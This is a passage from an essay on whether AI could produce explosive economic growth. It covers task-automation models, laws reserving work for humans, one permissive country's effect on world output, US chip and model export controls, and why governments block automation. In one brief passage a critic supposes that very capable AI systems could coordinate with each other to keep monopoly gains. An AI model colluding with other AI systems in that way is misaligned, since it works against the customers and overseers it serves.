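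Jones and Tonetti also calculate the effect on output if AI made some tasks free overnight and nothing else changed. Software is about 2% of American output, so infinite software would raise output by about 2% with an elasticity of 0.5, or about 0.9% with their preferred 0.3. Making all cognitive work, which they count as a third of the economy, infinitely productive would add about 18%. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a similar calculation from Jones's published essay, in which AI replaces half of all inputs and output rises by 19%.

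These numbers are so low partly because they assume that people whose work becomes free do nothing else. If everyone who had done cognitive work became equally productive at the remaining tasks, the 18% would be about 78%. That assumption is optimistic for an accountant who has to retrain as an electrician, but the gap between the two figures shows how much it matters to let people retrain.

### Whether the simulations have automation coming too slowly

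Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) replies that Jones and Tonetti extrapolate from machines that each did one job, whereas AI systems can now apply what they learn on one task to others. Their data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of this. The blog post predicts that robots will do general physical work as well as a typical person by around 2030, and that growth will reach at least 30% by 2040. It estimates that under the slower of Jones and Tonetti's calibrations, such robots would arrive only in the 2040s or later. The elasticity, by then as low as 0.2 in their work, would matter much less once human labour was no longer the weak link.

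The model also leaves out ways around a bottleneck. Coey (2026) points out in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that research in the model improves all tasks through a single stock of ideas, while real companies would concentrate on the tasks holding them back. The model also has no digital workers, whose numbers investment could increase. Jones and Tonetti assume that research will respond to funding as it did in the past, although AI may make it easier to find and combine earlier results.

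These are good reasons to expect technical bottlenecks to disappear sooner than in the simulations. The prediction about robots is uncertain, but Jones and Tonetti's slow calibration assumes that the next decades will resemble the last seven decades, and AI's recent progress makes that doubtful. In March, Jones and Tonetti described their slow and fast calibrations as two extremes and said they expected a mix of both.

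The replies are much weaker against a legal bottleneck, because neither better software nor a million digital workers can supply a licensed doctor's signature. If AI progress is fast, laws become more important to growth, because machines can then do more of the tasks that the law reserves for humans.

By Jones and Tonetti's rule of thumb, growth would eventually explode if machines took over a little more than 1.75% of the remaining human tasks each year, provided that no task stayed human for good. The historical rate is 1.7% in private business and 4.2% in computer manufacturing. Slightly below that threshold, growth would still climb to very high rates (19% a year in their private-business calibration), but only very slowly. A general slowdown in automation could therefore change the outcome. If AI could automate tasks at the computer industry's pace but approvals held a country's economy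 to the historical private-business rate, growth would rise very slowly instead of exploding.

### Which reserved tasks limit growth

The formula treats all tasks alike, but the effect of reserving a task for humans depends on how the rest of the economy uses it. Care for the elderly is mostly a final service, which people want for its own sake and chip factories don't need as an input. Suppose it makes up a tenth of spending and a law keeps the amount of care fixed, while machines raise the output of everything else by 40% a year. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, total output grows by 35% in the first year, and growth stays above 30% through the third. By the seventh year growth has fallen to 18%, because care has become so scarce relative to everything else that people spend more than half their income on it.

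In this example, the number of factories, robots and power stations can keep rising by 40% a year while measured growth in gross world product declines. A law that reserves final services for humans can therefore end explosive growth in the statistics without preventing an enormous industrial expansion. The same is true in Trammell and Korinek's economy with human consumer services, where the capital stock explodes and consumption lags behind.

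Transport is different because the factories that make machines need it. If every delivery requires a human driver, making twice as many robots takes twice as much steel and so twice as many drivers. Driving then plays the role of labour in Davidson's laptop example, and adding machines gives diminishing returns. Companies could build factories next to mines or use trains with one driver for a hundred wagons, but each workaround has a cost. Bayesian Investor expects that industrial expansion will not need the tasks left to humans after 2030. That may be true of tasks that are technically hard to automate, but not necessarily of those that politicians choose to protect.

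The effect of reserving a task for people also depends on how much the required human work grows with output. A rule that every power station must have a licensed operator does little to limit growth if one station can be ten times larger than today's. But a rule that every lorry must have a driver limits growth more as the economy expands, because the number of drivers has to grow with the freight.

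Reserving research tasks for people reduces growth less directly. Jones observes that computers invert matrices very quickly, while people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. If a law kept such decisions with people, automation would raise research output once rather than continually. Suppose people keep a tenth of research tasks, anyone may do them, and research effort rises 100-fold, as in the formula. Technology would end up about 4.4 times better than without the automation, given the economy-wide returns to research used earlier (λ/φ = 0.32). That gain is large, but it would not make growth explosive if it took several decades. Returns in software research may be several times higher, so a reservation there would allow much larger gains but also forgo much more.

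### Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that laws requiring doctors and lawyers to be human would not matter much once AI research is automated. Companies could automate that research first, and the resulting systems would speed up progress everywhere else. If he is right, most of the tasks that people today debate reserving for humans have little bearing on explosive growth.

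The first step is plausible, because few laws reserve any AI research for people. A simulation by Davidson and colleagues also gives the argument some support. Its explosion needed full automation of software research but only 5% automation in other sectors. Developers could probably reach that 5% without automating medicine or law.

But better AI does not reduce the number of tasks the law reserves for humans. The formula already treats machines as infinitely good at everything they are allowed to do, so further progress cannot raise the limit. If medicine, law and similar professions make up a tenth of all tasks, output can grow at most 100-fold at an elasticity of 0.5 with free entry, which is enough for many years of explosive growth. At an elasticity of 0.3 with entry closed, output could not triple. Aschenbrenner's conclusion holds only if the rest of the economy can partly make up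 for scarce professionals, or if many more people can join them.

The more serious difficulty is applying AI research in the rest of the economy. Infinite software adds only about 2% to output as long as it remains software. The simulated explosion gets past this limit through feedback loops, but in a real economy someone has to turn research results into chips, robots and power stations, which requires permission to build and often to operate. Jones and Tonetti also cite work by Benjamin Jones suggesting that bottlenecks could limit growth even when AI automates research and development.

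So the argument is stronger for the professions Aschenbrenner names than for regulation in general. Rules about doctors and courtroom lawyers would do little to stop machines from building more machines, although they could eventually hold down measured output. But rules about construction, freight and electricity could stop the expansion much earlier, however good the AI was.

### Legal limits in place of technical ones

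None of these models distinguishes legal limits from technical ones, since both count towards the human share f. Conversable Economist likewise lists political change as one of several possible weak links, alongside land and natural resources. Treating legal and technical limits alike is reasonable when calculating this year's output, but the difference matters over decades because people can change a law, break it or work around it.

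A legislature can remove a legal limit on automation in a day, whereas technical limits usually ease gradually as machines improve and become cheaper. Suppose laws reserve half of all tasks for humans long after machines could do most of them, and a government then cuts the reserved share to a tenth. At an elasticity of 0.5 with free entry, the possible gain in output would rise from 4-fold to 100-fold, leaving room for a further 25-fold increase. Companies would still need years to build the machines, but the technology would already exist. Growth could therefore be faster after a long ban than if automation had proceeded gradually.

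A government could also return tasks to people, for example by banning driverless lorries after an accident, and the human share of tasks would then rise again. Jones and Tonetti rule this out by assuming that a task never returns to people once machines have taken it over, which is sensible when cost decides who does the work.

When people evade restrictions on automation, humans do a smaller share of tasks than the law reserves for them. A patient who asks a chatbot about a rash instead of seeing a doctor has automated a diagnosis without any change in the law. Erdil and Besiroglu expect the value of AI to create powerful incentives for "eliminating or bypassing" restrictions. The incentive grows with the economy, because in the task model the price of the reserved work rises as everything else gets cheaper. In the example with a tenth of tasks reserved and an elasticity of 0.5, each person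 still working would earn about 100 times the original wage. Customers would have strong reasons to avoid paying that wage, and the protected workers would have equally strong reasons to defend the rule.

Employers can often automate most of a task that the law reserves for humans without breaking the law. If a radiologist must sign every report, a hospital can have software write the report and give the radiologist one minute to check it instead of ten to write it. The same number of radiologists can then handle ten times as many scans. If employers could do this for every reserved task, output in the model would also rise tenfold, with the same laws and the same number of licensed workers. A law that set a minimum time for each scan or limited how many reports a radiologist may sign in a day would prevent this.

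## Whether one permissive country could raise world growth

Suppose one country lets machines do every task they can, while all the others reserve enough tasks for people that their economies keep growing at 3% a year. Gross world product then grows at the average of the two rates, weighted by size. If the permissive country produces a share s of world output and grows at a rate g, world growth is

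s × g + (1 − s) × 3%

If the rest of the world grows at 3% and the permissive country grows at rate g, world growth reaches 30% only if that country's share of world output is at least 27% divided by (g − 3%). A country whose output doubles every year (g = 100%) needs about 28% of world output. At 50% growth it needs about 57%, and at 40% about 73%. A country growing at exactly 30% could not raise world growth to 30%, because the slower countries would pull the average down.

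The permissive country's share of world output rises every year, so if its growth stays above 30%, world growth will eventually pass 30% too. The table gives the number of years this takes.

| Starting share of world output | 100% growth | 50% growth | 40% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (about the United States) | 0.2 | 4 | 7 |
| 1% | 5.5 | 13 | 18 |
| 0.1% | 9 | 19 | 26 |
| 0.007% (Liechtenstein) | 13 | 26 | 34 |

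Liechtenstein produces roughly $8 billion a year out of a world total of about $115 trillion. Its small size would delay its effect on world growth surprisingly little. If both economies doubled every year, a country that started 14 times larger would become large enough to raise world growth only four years sooner. But halving Liechtenstein's growth rate from 100% to 50% would delay it by 13 years.

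The formula weights countries by the value of what they produce, which can grow much more slowly than the quantity. If a country doubled its output of software every year and made nothing else, the price of software would collapse. If the elasticity of substitution between its products and everyone else's is 2, the value of its output relative to the rest of the world's rises only with the square root of the relative quantity, and the nine-year wait in the table becomes eighteen. If the elasticity is below 1, the country's share shrinks as its relative output grows. A country that expands the whole range of goods and services avoids this problem, but it needs farms, factories and hospitals as well as data centres.

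### A lead that widens

The table assumes a constant growth rate. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay for the research group Forethought, Davidson considers a country whose growth accelerates. He asks whether the leader in AI could come to produce more than 99% of world output without attacking anyone, and he calls his answers speculative.

Davidson starts from hyperbolic growth, in which output follows Y(t) = Y<sub>0</sub>/(1 − kY<sub>0</sub>t), where Y<sub>0</sub> is initial output and k is a constant. The growth rate is kY, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose the leader's economy is 50% larger than a follower's. At 3% growth, the follower is about 14 years behind. If both countries move along the same accelerating path, the follower stays 14 years behind, but the ratio between their outputs grows. Once output doubles every two years,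 a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, which makes the leader's economy 128 times larger.

Trade complicates this, because countries that trade extensively grow more like a single economy. If every country had the same AI, the United States, with 25% of world output, could not outgrow the other 75% on its own. Davidson concludes that a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. He thinks the United States might reach that share, because Britain's share rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900. If American output also rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, its share would be about 72%. The comparison is weak, since Britain took four centuries and started from a far smaller share. Davidson's other route to a majority is an alliance of the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia. By his figures they produce about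 50.5% of world output, so the alliance would lose its majority if any one of them left.

No country is self-sufficient. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could make such chips alone. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country that doubled its output every year would recover in about 19 months, while one growing at 30% a year would need about four years. Davidson therefore finds it plausible that a leading country would accept this loss, or would end trade gradually to avoid it.

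Davidson takes the spread of technology more seriously. Other countries can copy what the leader had to invent, as China and Japan did during their fast growth in the twentieth century. American companies would also compete to sell AI services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. In Davidson's example, American AI systems instruct German workers in German factories, and the robots they build are in Germany. He tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a concerted effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks an American-led bloc that shuts out authoritarian countries is the most likely to try this.

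Critics disputed how fast copying would be. One argued that even if foreign engineers took the leader's products apart, they would need months to understand them, and that if AI had sped up the leader's research a hundredfold, the products would be obsolete by then. Davidson answered that these engineers would have AI too, perhaps bought from the leader, and that copying a finished product should be easier than designing one. Much of the disagreement is about whether other countries would have comparable AI in time. Another critic objected that nuclear weapons let Russia resist the United States, whose economy is fifteen times the size of Russia's. Nuclear deterrence limits the power a country gains from an economic lead, but it doesn't limit how fast output grows.

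The spread of technology between countries helps gross world product grow. Explosive world growth doesn't require one country to produce 99% of world output, and robots multiplying in Germany add to the total just as American ones do. Davidson's trade objection is also much weaker if other countries refuse to automate, because a bloc with 75% of world output cannot outgrow the permissive country while growing at 3%. The permissive country would then stay ahead without having to guard its technology, but its trading partners would grow slowly, and it might depend on them for supplies.

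### What a small country would need from the others

Liechtenstein would run out of room, because after thirteen doublings it would produce about $65 trillion a year on 160 square kilometres. The world now uses about 19 trillion watts of power, and at today's average energy use per dollar of output, Liechtenstein would need roughly 500 times as much energy as the sunlight that falls on it. Imported electricity would not solve the problem, because nearly all of it would turn into heat inside the country. Even if Liechtenstein became ten times as energy-efficient, it would still use 50 times as much energy as it receives from sunlight.

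A country like Kenya, with about 0.1% of world output and 580,000 square kilometres of land, has a better chance. Its output would have to double nine times, and solar panels would then have to cover roughly a third of the country. That is physically possible, but it would take an extraordinary amount of construction. So one permissive country could be enough only if it has the space or its companies can build abroad. Factories abroad would fall under the laws of countries that, by assumption, refuse full automation.

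A country can import money more easily than land. If each dollar of machines produces a dollar of output a year, $800 billion of foreign investment would raise Liechtenstein's output about a hundredfold, which is equivalent to between six and seven doublings. The $800 billion is under 3% of what the world invests in a year. A permissive country offering high returns could therefore grow much faster at first than its own savings would allow. The investment would partly come at the expense of other countries, whose growth might then fall below 3%.

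Minerals and specialised equipment are harder, because the permissive country might buy them from places where people still do the work. For example, Dutch law could reserve some jobs in ASML's factories for humans. Even if ASML sold every machine it made to the permissive country, its production would grow only as fast as those jobs allowed, which could limit the permissive country's own growth.

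The effect depends on how much of production relies on such imports. Suppose payments for them make up a constant share m of the permissive country's income, their quantity grows by 3% a year, and machines do everything else. Growth then settles at 3% + g/m, where g is the rate of technological progress, by the same reasoning as in Trammell and Korinek's example of scarce land. If technology improves by 1.5% a year, growth is 33% when the imports' share is 5%, but only 10.5% when it is 20%. Faster technological progress would raise both figures, while imports that were harder to replace than this calculation assumes would lower them. The country would have a strong reason to learn to make the imports itself, and AI researchers could help, but that would take time.

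Other governments may also restrict imports from the permissive country. Banning robots from car factories does little for car workers if dealers can import cars that robots built elsewhere, so a government that wants to protect those workers has a reason to tax or ban the imports too. Losing export markets would hurt a small permissive country more than a large one. A large country's own investment would absorb most of what it made, while a small country would have to sell abroad to pay for imports such as copper and chips.

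### How one government can limit automation in another

A country that permits all automation still needs chips, and the United States has considerable control over who gets them. Since October 2022, the American government has progressively tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced chips to China. Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. American officials had held since 2009 that providing computing power remotely did not count as an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

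*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Department of Commerce's export-control agency, closes much of that route. Since 19 November 2026, anyone sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world has needed an American licence if they know the data centre will supply a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places.

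The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles, and about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips reach the threshold. Data centres that work together as a unit count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the licence requirement by splitting chips between linked buildings. The requirement also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after it has the chips. Data centres that were serving such customers before the rule have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

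The Bureau of Industry and Security also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements. The bureau cites the risk that chips will be diverted, and the commerce secretary can add more countries. Governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter limits on their chip supply. Even if Malaysia let anyone run any AI system on its territory, its access to the necessary chips would depend partly on the US government.

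American officials have applied the same powers to AI models. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, an order that Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls unprecedented. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and the company disabled its newest models for everyone in response, as Fortune (2026) reported. If a country had automated its hospitals or factories with a foreign model, such an order could suddenly stop that work.

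None of these measures aims to prevent automation. The November rule concerns Chinese companies, and its stated justification is military and intelligence use. It exempts recommendation systems used by online shops and social media companies, and a Malaysian factory that replaces its workers with robots does not violate it. The rule is good evidence that one government can restrict computing in many other countries, but it provides little evidence about whether any government would do so to stop another country's economy from growing.

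The controls have also leaked, and American policy has both loosened and tightened. After the government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce an earlier worldwide licensing rule, Chinese companies may have obtained advanced chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia, according to Quartz (2026). In January 2026 officials moved from presumed refusal to case-by-case review for sales of some chips to China, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Ten months later they tightened the rules on renting chips abroad.

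So far, the new US restrictions are expected to delay Chinese developers. Moonshot AI thinks the gap between its major models could grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The restrictions could also push its rival Z.AI's next flagship model into 2027. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) say tighter controls give Beijing more reason to develop its own chips.

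A delay of a year or two would make little difference to the waiting times in the table. Lasting controls that slowed the growth of a country's computing power, and therefore of its whole economy, would matter much more. If they reduced growth from 100% to 50%, a permissive country with 0.1% of world output would need 19 years instead of nine.

Most countries are in a weaker position than China. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told 80,000 Hours in a 2026 interview that if America stopped selling chips to Europe, Europe would have none, whereas China would build its own. He estimates that a coalition of mid-sized powers would need about $500 billion over four years, and some 3 million of Nvidia's recent Blackwell-class chips, to build an AI model as good as the best American ones. It would probably also need American coding agents at first. He guesses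 that every six months of delay adds at least $100 billion to the price, and he doesn't expect the project to happen.

The coalition would have bargaining power because the Netherlands has ASML, and South Korea and Japan supply memory chips and manufacturing equipment that Nvidia relies on. Leicht thinks these countries could trade continued supplies for a share of the finished chips. An American boom would also need their cooperation as long as America could not replace what they make.

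This weakens the argument from variety, which holds that at least one of so many governments will permit automation. Building advanced chips requires the consent of several particular governments, and a refusal by one of them could hold back everyone else, though the refusing country would lose sales and risk retaliation. Davidson's claim is therefore strongest for the United States, which controls much of the chip supply and could reach the required share within a few years. The claim is next strongest for China, which has about a fifth of world output and a very broad manufacturing base, and it would be stronger if China could make advanced chips without foreign help. A small country could raise world growth only if the large ones let it, so the number of small countries that might permit automation matters less than it seems to.

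### What happens to people in countries that refuse

If one country doubled its output every year, gross world product could grow by 30% in a year while nearly three quarters of the world's output came from countries growing at 3%. The global growth rate would therefore be almost no guide to how most people lived.

People in other countries could gain from cheaper imports. Suppose they spend a fifth of their income on things that the permissive country learns to make almost for free, and the elasticity of substitution between these and everything else is 0.5. Their living standards would rise by about 56%, partly because they could spend the savings on other things. Spread over ten years, that adds about 4.6 percentage points to annual growth. This is a one-time gain, however, so the extra growth ends once the imports are nearly free. The gain would be smaller if governments taxed these imports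 to protect workers, and imports would do little to lower the price of services that the law reserves for people, such as nursing.

Leicht accepts that growth abroad would help other countries' economies in the near term, but he worries more about their loss of relative power. A country that gets each discovery a few months late may lose little if factories take two years to use it. But if production speeds up, the leader can test each discovery, learn from the results and move on to the next before others have started, and its advantage compounds.

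Countries that own something the permissive economy cannot replace could do much better. As machine-made goods became abundant, copper, land and ASML's equipment would become more expensive relative to them. The division of the gains would depend partly on competition between AI companies. In Davidson's German example, a single American AI company could charge monopoly prices and keep most of the gains, while competition among several might leave most of them with the German firms that own the factories. One critic doubts that competition would do this, because very capable AI systems could coordinate with each other. The critic compares the outcome to colonial trade, in which Europeans built mines and railways in Africa and India and took much of the profit.

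Savers abroad could benefit by owning shares in the permissive country's companies. An investment of $10,000 that returned 30% a year would be worth about $138,000 after ten years. If Liechtenstein were the permissive country, much of what it produced in such a boom would count as its output but belong to foreigners. Households without savings would receive nothing directly, and might lose if investors moved money abroad instead of equipping workers at home. Foreign owners would depend on the permissive country's government, which could tax their profits or refuse to pay them out.

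People could also move there, though a country that needs no workers has little economic reason to admit them. Migrants would gain if they had savings or if the government shared its revenue with new residents. Neither is likely for most people, and a country of 40,000 could not house many migrants anyway. Visiting is more practical. For example, a patient could fly in for an operation by a robot that is illegal at home.

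Borders also limit redistribution. A government can tax what companies produce on its territory and what its residents earn elsewhere. If American companies build automated factories in Germany, their output counts as German and Germany can tax it. If Germany forbids the factories, it can still tax the dividends of Germans who own shares in factories elsewhere, and it can put tariffs on what those factories sell to Germany. The government that allowed the factories collects the rest of the revenue and has no obligation to share it with other countries.

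## Why governments permit or block automation

A government that permitted full automation could tax the resulting boom, so economists have looked for reasons why any government would refuse. In some of their models, voters favor blocking to protect the value of their skills, and in others, rulers block to keep power. The models specify when governments choose to block, and gains as large as those from AI can change that choice.

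### Voters whose skills would lose value

*Choosing Not To Grow* (Krusell and Rios-Rull, 1992) models how a democracy could vote against growth. People in the model live for three periods, as young, middle-aged and then old. Those who work with the same technology for the first two periods become managers in the third and earn more by directing less skilled workers. In each period, voters decide whether to effectively ban a new technology by imposing a 100% tax on businesses that use it.

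Managers and future managers vote for the ban because their pay depends on how many young workers join them, and a new technology would draw the young away. The young vote against the ban because they have no skills to protect and could learn the better technology. Old workers without special skills also oppose it, since they face less competition when young people leave work to study. The generations are equally large, so if all the young want growth, the ban passes only if more than three quarters of the middle-aged and old have skills tied to existing technologies.

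In the example economies that Krusell and Ríos-Rull computed, the initial distribution of skills determines whether people keep adopting new technologies or stop for good. A ban can sustain itself, because young people who cannot learn the banned technology train in an old one and later vote to protect it. A later version of the theory, *Vested Interests in a Positive Theory of Stagnation and Growth* (Krusell and Ríos-Rull, 1996), produces long cycles instead, in which people who profited from the last innovation keep the next one illegal until they leave the economy.

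AI could change how the young vote. In the model, young people favour growth because there is always a better skill to learn. If machines could do every job, there would be no such skill, and young people without savings would have as much reason as managers to want automation banned.

Compensation might win over workers who oppose automation. If wages make up 60% of output and the economy grows by 30% a year once machines take over, paying all former workers their old wages would cost 16% of output after five years and about 4% after ten. Krusell and Ríos-Rull leave such payments out of their model because governments cannot fully commit to making them, but they acknowledge that including them might fundamentally change the results. Commitment would be especially hard with AI, because workers replaced by machines can no longer strike and would have only their votes to hold the government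 to its promise.

A minority can sometimes block automation. The economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups whose members each have a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little. Suppose a rule earns 40,000 radiologists an extra $100,000 each a year and costs 130 million households $50 each a year. The households lose $2.5 billion more in total than the radiologists gain, but few people would write to a legislator about $50. The rule survives as long as the radiologists put more effective pressure on politicians than the households do.

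This advantage may shrink as AI improves. In the task model, reserved work becomes more expensive relative to everything else, and households would notice if the $50 became $5,000. Some of those who would gain from automation are also already well organised. A hospital chain that could save billions on staff, or an AI company that could sell to it, has as much reason to lobby as any profession.

### Rulers who fear losing power

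*Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) argues that elites block a technology when it threatens their political power, because nobody can credibly promise to compensate them once they have lost it. Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that lost income is the main obstacle, since a group that stays in power can tax the people who gain from the technology. Britain's landed aristocracy supported industrialisation even though it hurt land values, and kept much of its political power for decades afterwards.

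In their model, a ruler taxes a fixed share of output. A new technology multiplies output by α, but it may also enrich the ruler's rivals or cause unrest in unexpected places. Citizens then decide whether to replace the ruler. The ruler blocks the technology if

chance of survival after blocking > α × chance of survival after adopting

Suppose a ruler who adopts a new technology has a 70% chance of staying in power. If the technology adds 10% to output, blocking it is better for the ruler only if doing so raises that chance above 77%. If it adds 50%, the chance would have to exceed 105%, which is impossible, so the ruler adopts the technology.

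Acemoglu and Robinson set the ruler's advantage over challengers at μ if the ruler adopts the technology and γμ if the ruler blocks it. The ruler then blocks when γ > α + 3(α − 1)/(2μ). When μ is near zero, citizens readily replace a ruler who blocks the technology, so the ruler adopts it. When μ is ½ or more, the ruler is safe either way and adopts it for the extra revenue. Blocking happens between these values, when rulers have some security but fear losing it. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this is why the Russian and Austro-Hungarian elites resisted industry while the British did not, though they call such interpretations speculative.

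In the basic model, a ruler is very unlikely to block automation that would produce explosive growth. A ruler who adopts a technology has at least an even chance of staying in power, so no ruler in the model blocks one that doubles output. But governments seldom decide on automation all at once. They might consider driverless lorries one year and automated diagnosis the next, each adding perhaps 1% to output, and a modest political risk is enough to outweigh a gain that small. The result also depends on the assumption that adopters have at least an even chance of survival. A ruler who expected to survive with a probability of 95% without AI and 10% with it would turn down even a ninefold rise in output.

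Rulers are also more likely to block new technology if they have income that it doesn't increase, such as rents from land. This income gives them more to lose if they are removed from office, but doesn't increase what they gain from adopting the technology. An educated workforce makes blocking less likely, because it raises the gain from new technology relative to those rents.

Foreign threats discourage blocking. In an extension of the model, a country with higher output is less likely to be successfully invaded. If the threat is serious enough, the ruler blocks only if the chance of surviving domestic opposition after blocking exceeds α² times the chance after adopting. For the earlier ruler with a 70% chance after adopting, and a technology that adds 20% to output, the chance after blocking would have to exceed 84% without a foreign threat and 100% with a serious one.

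### Governments that do not need workers

Countries rich in oil or minerals often have slower growth and more poverty than countries with diverse economies, a pattern known as the resource curse. According to one explanation, a government funded by oil has little reason to educate its people because it doesn't depend on taxing them. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) extends this to AI, arguing that governments invest in people who bring in revenue or could remove them from office. Once machines bring in the revenue, governments no longer have the first reason to invest in people.

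Most rich countries are still far from that point. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, according to *The Intelligence Curse*, while oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine expect AI to make rich countries' finances look more like those of oil states.

Under the theory of an AI resource curse, governments would neglect their people but would not block automation. A government that lives off taxes on AI companies would want more automation, so the theory makes explosive growth more likely, even if most people gain little from it. The original resource curse can lead a government to resist automation. A ruler with plenty of oil money can do without the growth that automation would bring, and may prefer a poor country under firm control to a rich one whose people might demand a new government.

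Governments with similar resource wealth can treat their citizens very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute such differences to how much rulers fear revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt will restrain governments that have AI surveillance and armed drones, and put more hope in democratic institutions like those Norway had before it found oil.

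Princeton University describes a model that supports the emphasis on timing. In this model, regions with more human and social capital before extraction begins are much more likely to avoid the resource curse, although a fall in commodity prices can still push a diversified region into dependence. But the real-world comparisons are weak evidence. A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected online that the essay contrasts Norway with the Congo even though they differ in too many other ways.

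### Revenue, rivals and falling costs

Growth normally raises tax revenue, but automation could lower it at first. If a government taxes wages at 35% and profits at 15%, and wages are 60% of output, it collects 27% of output. If all wages turned into profits, it would collect only 15%, and output would have to rise by 80% to restore its revenue. That would take a little over two years at 30% growth but 20 years at 3%. A finance ministry should therefore welcome explosive growth but worry about automation that replaces workers without causing it. The government could raise the tax on profits, but companies might then move their profits abroad.

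Erdil and Besiroglu argue that military rivalry also gives governments a reason to permit automation. Better AI could give a country an overwhelming advantage over its adversaries, so they expect any agreement to slow AI down to be only partly effective. They compare AI to nuclear weapons rather than nuclear power. Arms control has limited the spread of nuclear weapons without stopping it, and they think that governments want AI for similar reasons and that AI offers far more economic value than nuclear power ever did.

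The comparison is convincing for developing AI but less so for using it. The United States has maintained a large nuclear arsenal but has started building very few civilian reactors since the 1970s. It could treat military and civilian AI just as differently. But military strength depends on chips, electricity, factories and freight, so rivalry could lead governments to remove the most important barriers to explosive growth while leaving many professions protected.

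Falling costs make limits on development harder to maintain, because a regulator can watch a few companies that spend billions of dollars but not everyone who has a few hundred thousand. At the rates of software progress that Erdil and Besiroglu cite, in ten years developers will need between 180 and 10,000 times fewer arithmetic operations to reach a given ability, and a government would have to lower its legal limit by the same factor to keep developers from reaching it. With cheaper hardware as well, the cost of a $1 billion training run would fall to between $6,000 and $350,000.

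Erdil and Besiroglu accept that large, visible AI failures could frighten people into supporting strict rules. They also admit that there are few comparable cases in history, because hardly any technology could raise output tenfold.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, argue that competition would weaken restrictions even without military rivalry. Companies that keep slow human decision-makers lose business to companies that don't, and the larger the unused opportunity, the more someone stands to gain by taking it. This is persuasive where the law allows full automation. But if the law requires every hospital in a country to employ human doctors, no hospital loses business to a domestic rival by complying.

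Governments can also discourage automation without intending to. Gans (2024) cites research by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo on medical implants, where patenting fell by 35% after the courts seemed likely to extend manufacturers' liability. Uncertainty about who pays when an AI system makes a mistake could similarly discourage automation, even where it is legal.

### Competition between cities

*Spatial Competition, Innovation and Institutions* (2020), by the economists Klaus Desmet, Avner Greif and Stephen Parente, presents a theory of how competition can overcome resistance to machines. It models cities where craft guilds of skilled workers can block a machine that would lower their earnings. Whether a guild wants to block the machine depends on how easily customers can buy from another city.

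Suppose a new loom lets one weaver do the work of two and halves the price of cloth. If customers have nowhere else to shop, sales might rise by only 40%, and the city would need 30% fewer weavers. If customers can easily buy from several cities, sales might quadruple as they switch from other suppliers, and the city would need twice as many weavers. With enough competition, the gains are large enough to compensate any workers who still lose, and the weavers' guild stops resisting. If distance or trade barriers keep rival goods out, the guild keeps blocking the loom. Desmet, Greif and Parente use this mechanism to explain why England industrialised so much earlier than China.

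Ogilvie (2014), in *The Economics of Guilds*, describes another way competition weakened the guilds. Industry moved to the countryside, where no city could fully enforce its guild rules because people from many other cities also wanted to do business there. Around the same time, Amsterdam barred merchant guilds and Leiden abolished its craft guilds.

This kind of competition pressures governments to permit automation in industries that sell across borders, such as cars or software. The pressure is much weaker for services that people buy locally. A nursing home in Lyon won't lose residents to an automated one in Seoul. Road freight and construction are also local, though high costs in those industries make a country's exporters less competitive.

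Under full automation, a fourfold rise in sales creates no jobs for weavers because machines do all the work. Weavers gain only if the loom's owners or the government share the profits with them, which again raises the problem of whether a promise to share is credible.

### When restraint may be the better choice

Governments may give up the benefits of automation for selfish reasons, but one that cared only about its citizens might also restrict AI if it could kill them. According to the Princeton Bendheim Center for Finance (2023) summary of a talk by Charles Jones, AI differs fundamentally from nuclear technology because it combines a risk of extinction with incredible potential benefits. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks how much risk those benefits would justify.

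In Jones's analysis, Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, around six times average annual consumption. If each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% risk of human extinction, another year is worth the risk as long as people value a year of life at less than ten times their annual consumption (10% divided by 1%). If the risk is 2%, the limit falls to five times, so Americans should stop using advanced AI at once.

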